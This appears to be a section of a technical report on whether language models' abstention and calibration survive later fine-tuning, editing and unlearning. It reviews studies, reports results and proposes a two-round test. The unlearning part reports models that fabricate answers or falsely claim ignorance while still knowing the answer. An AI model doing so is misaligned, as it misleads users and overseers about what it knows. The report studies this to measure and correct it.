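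SEAT and HCNR address the damage from one later fine-tune, which removed much or all of the abstention that developers had taught during alignment. Shen and colleagues used SEAT to prevent the damage, and Shi and colleagues used HCNR to repair it. Neither group reports fine-tuning the resulting model again, so their results don't show whether the abstention would survive another update.

No published study appears to have applied one of the methods in this report and then measured, after each of a series of later updates, whether the model still says "I don't know". *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* tested truthfulness and hallucination detection, but only after single fine-tunes of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still describes the effect of training data on abstention during realistic supervised fine-tuning as underexplored.

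### Abstention training followed by safety training

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* contains the closest direct test. The researchers needed models with both kinds of refusal, so they trained three chat models first with CRaFT, the refusal-aware method that drops questions with conflicting labels, and then with FalseReject, which teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests but answer harmless ones that look similar. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers at each stage. The models declined the remaining questions.

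| Model and questions | Original: correct / wrong | After CRaFT: correct / wrong | After safety training too: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 63.1 / 19.8 | 51.6 / 8.7 | 57.5 / 12.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 26.5 / 42.1 | 18.3 / 21.0 | 24.0 / 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 45.3 / 30.3 | 43.8 / 11.0 | 44.8 / 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 13.1 / 52.1 | 15.6 / 30.3 | 16.3 / 29.3 |
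| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 68.2 / 19.6 | 53.3 / 9.2 | 67.5 / 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 26.3 / 33.9 | 20.3 / 24.4 | 25.4 / 15.2 |

CRaFT had halved Llama's wrong answers on Natural Questions, but the later training brought back about two thirds of the wrong answers it had removed. On TriviaQA, the later training brought back 30%. Qwen kept nearly all of its improvement. Gemma did better after the second round of training than after the first, because it answered many more TriviaQA questions correctly without making more mistakes. Later fine-tuning can therefore reduce over-abstention as well as remove useful abstention.

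Safety training by itself also makes models abstain more, which makes it harder to tell whether CRaFT's effect lasted. With safety training alone, Qwen's wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 52.1% to 30.4%, about the same rate as with both kinds of training, so CRaFT may not have contributed to the low error rate there. On TriviaQA, CRaFT's effect probably did last, since Qwen got 20.6% wrong with safety training alone and 11.6% with both.

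This was also a mild test, because the learning rate was 25 times lower than in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments and the second dataset trained the model on when to refuse. Fine-tuning on product questions that all come with answers could weaken the protection much more.

The order of training mattered too. When CRaFT followed safety training, Llama declined 75% of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, up from 12% after safety training alone. Combining the two datasets in a single run also worked less well than CRaFT followed by safety training, with all three models giving fewer correct answers and more wrong ones on TriviaQA.

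### Confidence thresholds over a series of tasks

Shihab, Akter and Sharma's *Continual Calibration* (2026) fine-tuned five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on eight sequences of tasks. Each model was trained with LoRA for three epochs on 10,000 examples of each task.

The researchers tested whether confidence thresholds set earlier still worked as the model changed. For each multiple-choice question, the system lists every option whose −ln(probability) is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the list contained the correct option about 90% of the time, then kept it fixed. Coverage is the share of lists that contain the correct option. If a developer let the system answer only when the list had a single option, a fall in coverage would mean more confident mistakes.

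Across the seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of about 21 percentage points and accuracy by about 5. The gap was widest for Llama 3 8B on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks, where coverage fell by 31 points and accuracy by 3.

The researchers then tried methods that preserve earlier abilities and, separately, tried recalibrating the finished model. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the hardest sequence, which mixed several kinds of task.

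| Method | Accuracy lost | Coverage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, old thresholds | 8.3 points | 33.1 points |
| EWC, old thresholds | 4.1 points | 28.5 points |
| Learning without forgetting, old thresholds | 3.8 points | 27.9 points |
| Replay of 5% of earlier data, old thresholds | 1.7 points | 22.8 points |
| New temperature for each task | – | 11.4 points |
| One new threshold, from the latest task | – | 12.8 points |
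| One new threshold, from all tasks together | – | 5.6 points |
| New threshold for each task | – | 1.8 points |

Kaplan and colleagues took their self-distillation loss from Learning without forgetting, so versions of self-distillation, EWC and replay have all been tested over a series of updates. All three reduced the loss of accuracy, but none kept the old thresholds usable. The replayed data were earlier task examples, not abstentions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protection from replaying abstentions would last.

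Setting a new threshold requires no training. The trainer runs the current model on, say, 200 labelled questions for a task, sorts the scores of the correct options, and takes the 181st lowest (201 × 0.9 = 180.9, rounded up). If new questions come from the same source, the score of a new question's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the order, so the probability that it falls at or below the threshold is at least 181/201, just over 90%. A single threshold for all tasks guarantees 90% only on average, so coverage could be 97% on one task and 83% on another.

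A new threshold can restore coverage without making the model more useful. A model that has completely forgotten a task could still reach 90% coverage by listing nearly every option. The trainer should therefore also track how long the lists are, or how many questions the system still answers.

The size of the reported losses is open to doubt. Shihab and colleagues describe one run of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in detail. After the model was trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage fell from 87% to 34% on an unrelated task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on that task hardly changed, but it had started at 30%, close to chance for three options, so it had little room to fall. By the end of the training sequence, average coverage over the six tasks was 93%, slightly higher than before training. Yet the summary for the same model and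 sequence gives a 15-point loss at the end, averaged over three runs. Coverage swung in both directions during the detailed run, which is a good enough reason to refit thresholds, but the run is weak evidence that coverage steadily collapses.

An earlier study, *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (2024), also found that continual learning leaves models poorly calibrated and that reusing stored examples improved recalibration. It studied other kinds of models and left language tasks for later work. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) updates a language model's calibration after each question in a stream of 2,000 from four datasets. Because the calibration is continually updated, this doesn't test whether a single correction lasts.

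### After a thousand edits

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model's weights. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts that the edits did not target. The test gave the model passages that supported either its answer from memory or a different answer. Some of the conflicting passages gave a genuine update, and others made a false claim.

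The difference between the two answers' log probabilities showed which one the model favoured and how confident it was. Anand sorted these decisions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate as the system accepted more of them. The area under the resulting curve rises when confidence becomes a worse guide to which decisions are right.

| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Increase in area |
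|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as the edits | 62.5% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits with LoRA | 62.8% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits with MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Much stronger random noise | 37.3% | 26.0 | 0.088 |

LoRA editing left MMLU accuracy unchanged but tripled perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. Noise that raised perplexity almost as much harmed the ranking nearly as much, so some of LoRA's effect may come from general damage to the model. The result for MEMIT, which directly calculates changes to a few feed-forward matrices, is more convincing because perplexity rose much less.

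Changing the temperature wouldn't repair this loss, because the area depends only on how the decisions are ranked. The damage also varied with the order of the edits. Applying the same 1,000 LoRA edits to a Mistral model in three different orders increased the area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. Anand ran five combinations of model and editing method, and three ended at chance accuracy on MMLU but still passed the usual test of whether the edits had worked.

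These results show that a model's accuracy and its success at learning new facts can both look fine while its confidence on other questions becomes less reliable. Because the models always had to choose between two answers, we can't tell from these results whether editing makes a model less likely to abstain.

### When "I don't know" becomes the right answer

An update can also make a previously known answer unknown. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) tested edits that describe an event and therefore change several facts at once. An event can leave open a question such as who captains the football club Inter Miami. The test has 797 questions whose correct answer becomes "unknown" and 1,374 that still have a definite answer. In general, models were significantly less reliable on the questions whose answers had become unknown.

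Unlearning deliberately removes knowledge from a model for privacy or safety. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models express ignorance when asked about the removed information. It evaluated nine unlearning methods on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, using questions about hazardous biology.

When a model declined a question, the researchers asked again in a second turn. The table shows how many questions it declined at first and how many it declined both times. RMU and BLUR are unlearning methods that disrupt the model's internal activations for the text it should forget.

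| Method | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

The unlearning method RMU removed the knowledge well, but the model then made up answers. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it invented a description. Training the model to say "I don't know" helped at first, but when asked again, it answered most of the questions it had declined.

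One method trained models only to respond "I don't know", without removing the knowledge first. These models often declined to answer but could still pick the right options in a multiple-choice test. Their abstentions were false because relabelling a question as unknown does not make a model forget the answer.

Models trained with other methods, which lower the probability of the correct answers, often chose "I don't know" when it was option E, but they chose option E about as often when it said "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, a model trained with one of these methods, NPO, chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

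ReVa, the remedy that Gu and colleagues propose, works on the model's internal activations. It takes a "refusal state" from 20 prompts that the RMU model declined, then trains the model to produce similar activations on the text it should have forgotten:

loss = average over tokens of ‖*h* − *c* × *r*‖²

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *r* is the refusal direction and *c* sets its strength. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for the method that trained only "I don't know" responses.

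ReVa worked less well in multiple-choice tests, where the RMU model repaired with it chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time. The refusal rates also count any refusal, whether the model says it doesn't know or won't help. The distinction matters for questions about dangerous biology, because the two kinds of refusal share part of their internal direction. Gu and colleagues didn't study how later fine-tuning affects the repaired models.

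### How each method goes out of date

"I don't know" labels become false when the model learns the answer. Suppose a replay set contains 2,000 questions that the original model couldn't answer, and an update teaches the model the answers to 300 of them. Reusing the set in the next round would train the model to decline those 300 questions. Zhu and colleagues found that labels can become outdated even within one run, and the problem should grow over several updates. If an update instead makes the model forget a fact, reusing the old training answer would train the model on a fact it no longer knows, with the risks that Gekhman and colleagues described.

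A fitted temperature stops working when an update changes how far apart the model's scores are. A temperature of 2 suited the earlier example, where four options scored 2, 0, 0 and 0 and the model was right 48% of the time. If an update doubles the top score without improving accuracy, the same temperature gives 71% confidence, and the trainer would need a temperature of 4 to correct this. If the update halves the top score instead, the old temperature gives 35%, which is too low.

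If a method penalises drift from a reference model, the trainer must decide after each update whether to keep the original model as the reference or replace it with the updated one. The original model has all of its abstentions but none of the facts that earlier updates taught, while the updated model has those facts but also any damage from earlier rounds. A method that preserved 95% of the remaining abstentions in each update would keep only about 60% after ten. Combining SEAT with self-distillation might offer a compromise, with the original model as SEAT's reference and a recent copy as the teacher, but this combination is untested.

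The next fine-tune can change the weights that HCNR restored, and repeating the repair could erase useful changes. After several updates, some of the weights HCNR selects may store facts from earlier rounds, but its score for the new task would cover only the latest round. So the trainer would need examples from every update worth keeping.

| Method | What to repeat after each update |
|---|---|
| Filtering or relabelling | Sort the next training questions again with the current model |
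| Abstention replay | Remove questions that the model can now answer |
| SEAT or self-distillation | Choose a reference model and apply the penalty during the new training |
| Temperature or confidence threshold | Refit it on labelled questions of each kind that users ask |
| Separate selector that judges answers | Retrain it on answers from the current model |
| HCNR | Score and restore the weights again, then test facts from earlier updates |

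Refitting a temperature or a threshold takes the least work, because the trainer can reuse the same labelled questions as long as they stay out of all training data and their answers remain correct.

### A proposed two-round test

The following proposed test would show whether a method's protection survives one later round of fine-tuning and whether repeating the method helps.

The trainer prepares two unrelated training sets, such as contracts for round 1 and product manuals for round 2. The only abstentions in either set should be those the method adds. The test questions fall into four groups, and the right response to some of them changes between rounds.

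| Test questions | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the original model, never used in training | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Facts taught in round 1, in new wording | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| Facts taught in round 2, in new wording | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |
| Unknown and never taught | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

The last group should include questions close to each training set and questions far from both. After each round, the trainer should also ask every question without letting the model abstain, so that abstaining on a question about a contract the model has forgotten is counted as forgetting rather than over-abstention.

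In round 1, one copy of the model gets ordinary fine-tuning and another gets the protective method. Each copy then goes through two separate versions of round 2, one with each kind of training, which produces four models.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | How much abstention remains without protection |
| Protected | Ordinary | Whether protection from round 1 lasts |
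| Protected | Protected | Whether repeating the method works |
| Ordinary | Protected | Whether protection helps if it starts late |

The main measure is the refusal gap, which is the abstention rate on never-taught questions minus the rate on known ones. Suppose the gap after round 1 is 60 points for a copy of the model trained with protection and 10 for a copy trained without it. After an ordinary second round, the gaps are 25 and 5 points. The protected copy's advantage has shrunk from 50 points to 20, so 40% of it has survived. The trainer should report both abstention rates alongside the gap.

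To test calibration, the trainer fits a temperature and an acceptance threshold after round 1, using labelled questions outside the test set. After round 2, the trainer uses the old values to measure ECE and the accuracy of accepted answers, then refits both values and measures again. If refitting restores ECE but AUROC is still lower than after round 1, the update has made the model's confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

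With 1,000 questions in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two refusal gaps is about 5 or 6 points. Results could vary by more than that between training runs, so the trainer should train each version at least three times and repeat the test with the two training sets in reverse order. Two rounds are also too few to distinguish a single drop from a steady decline, so a trainer who expects monthly updates should continue training the most promising version for several more rounds.
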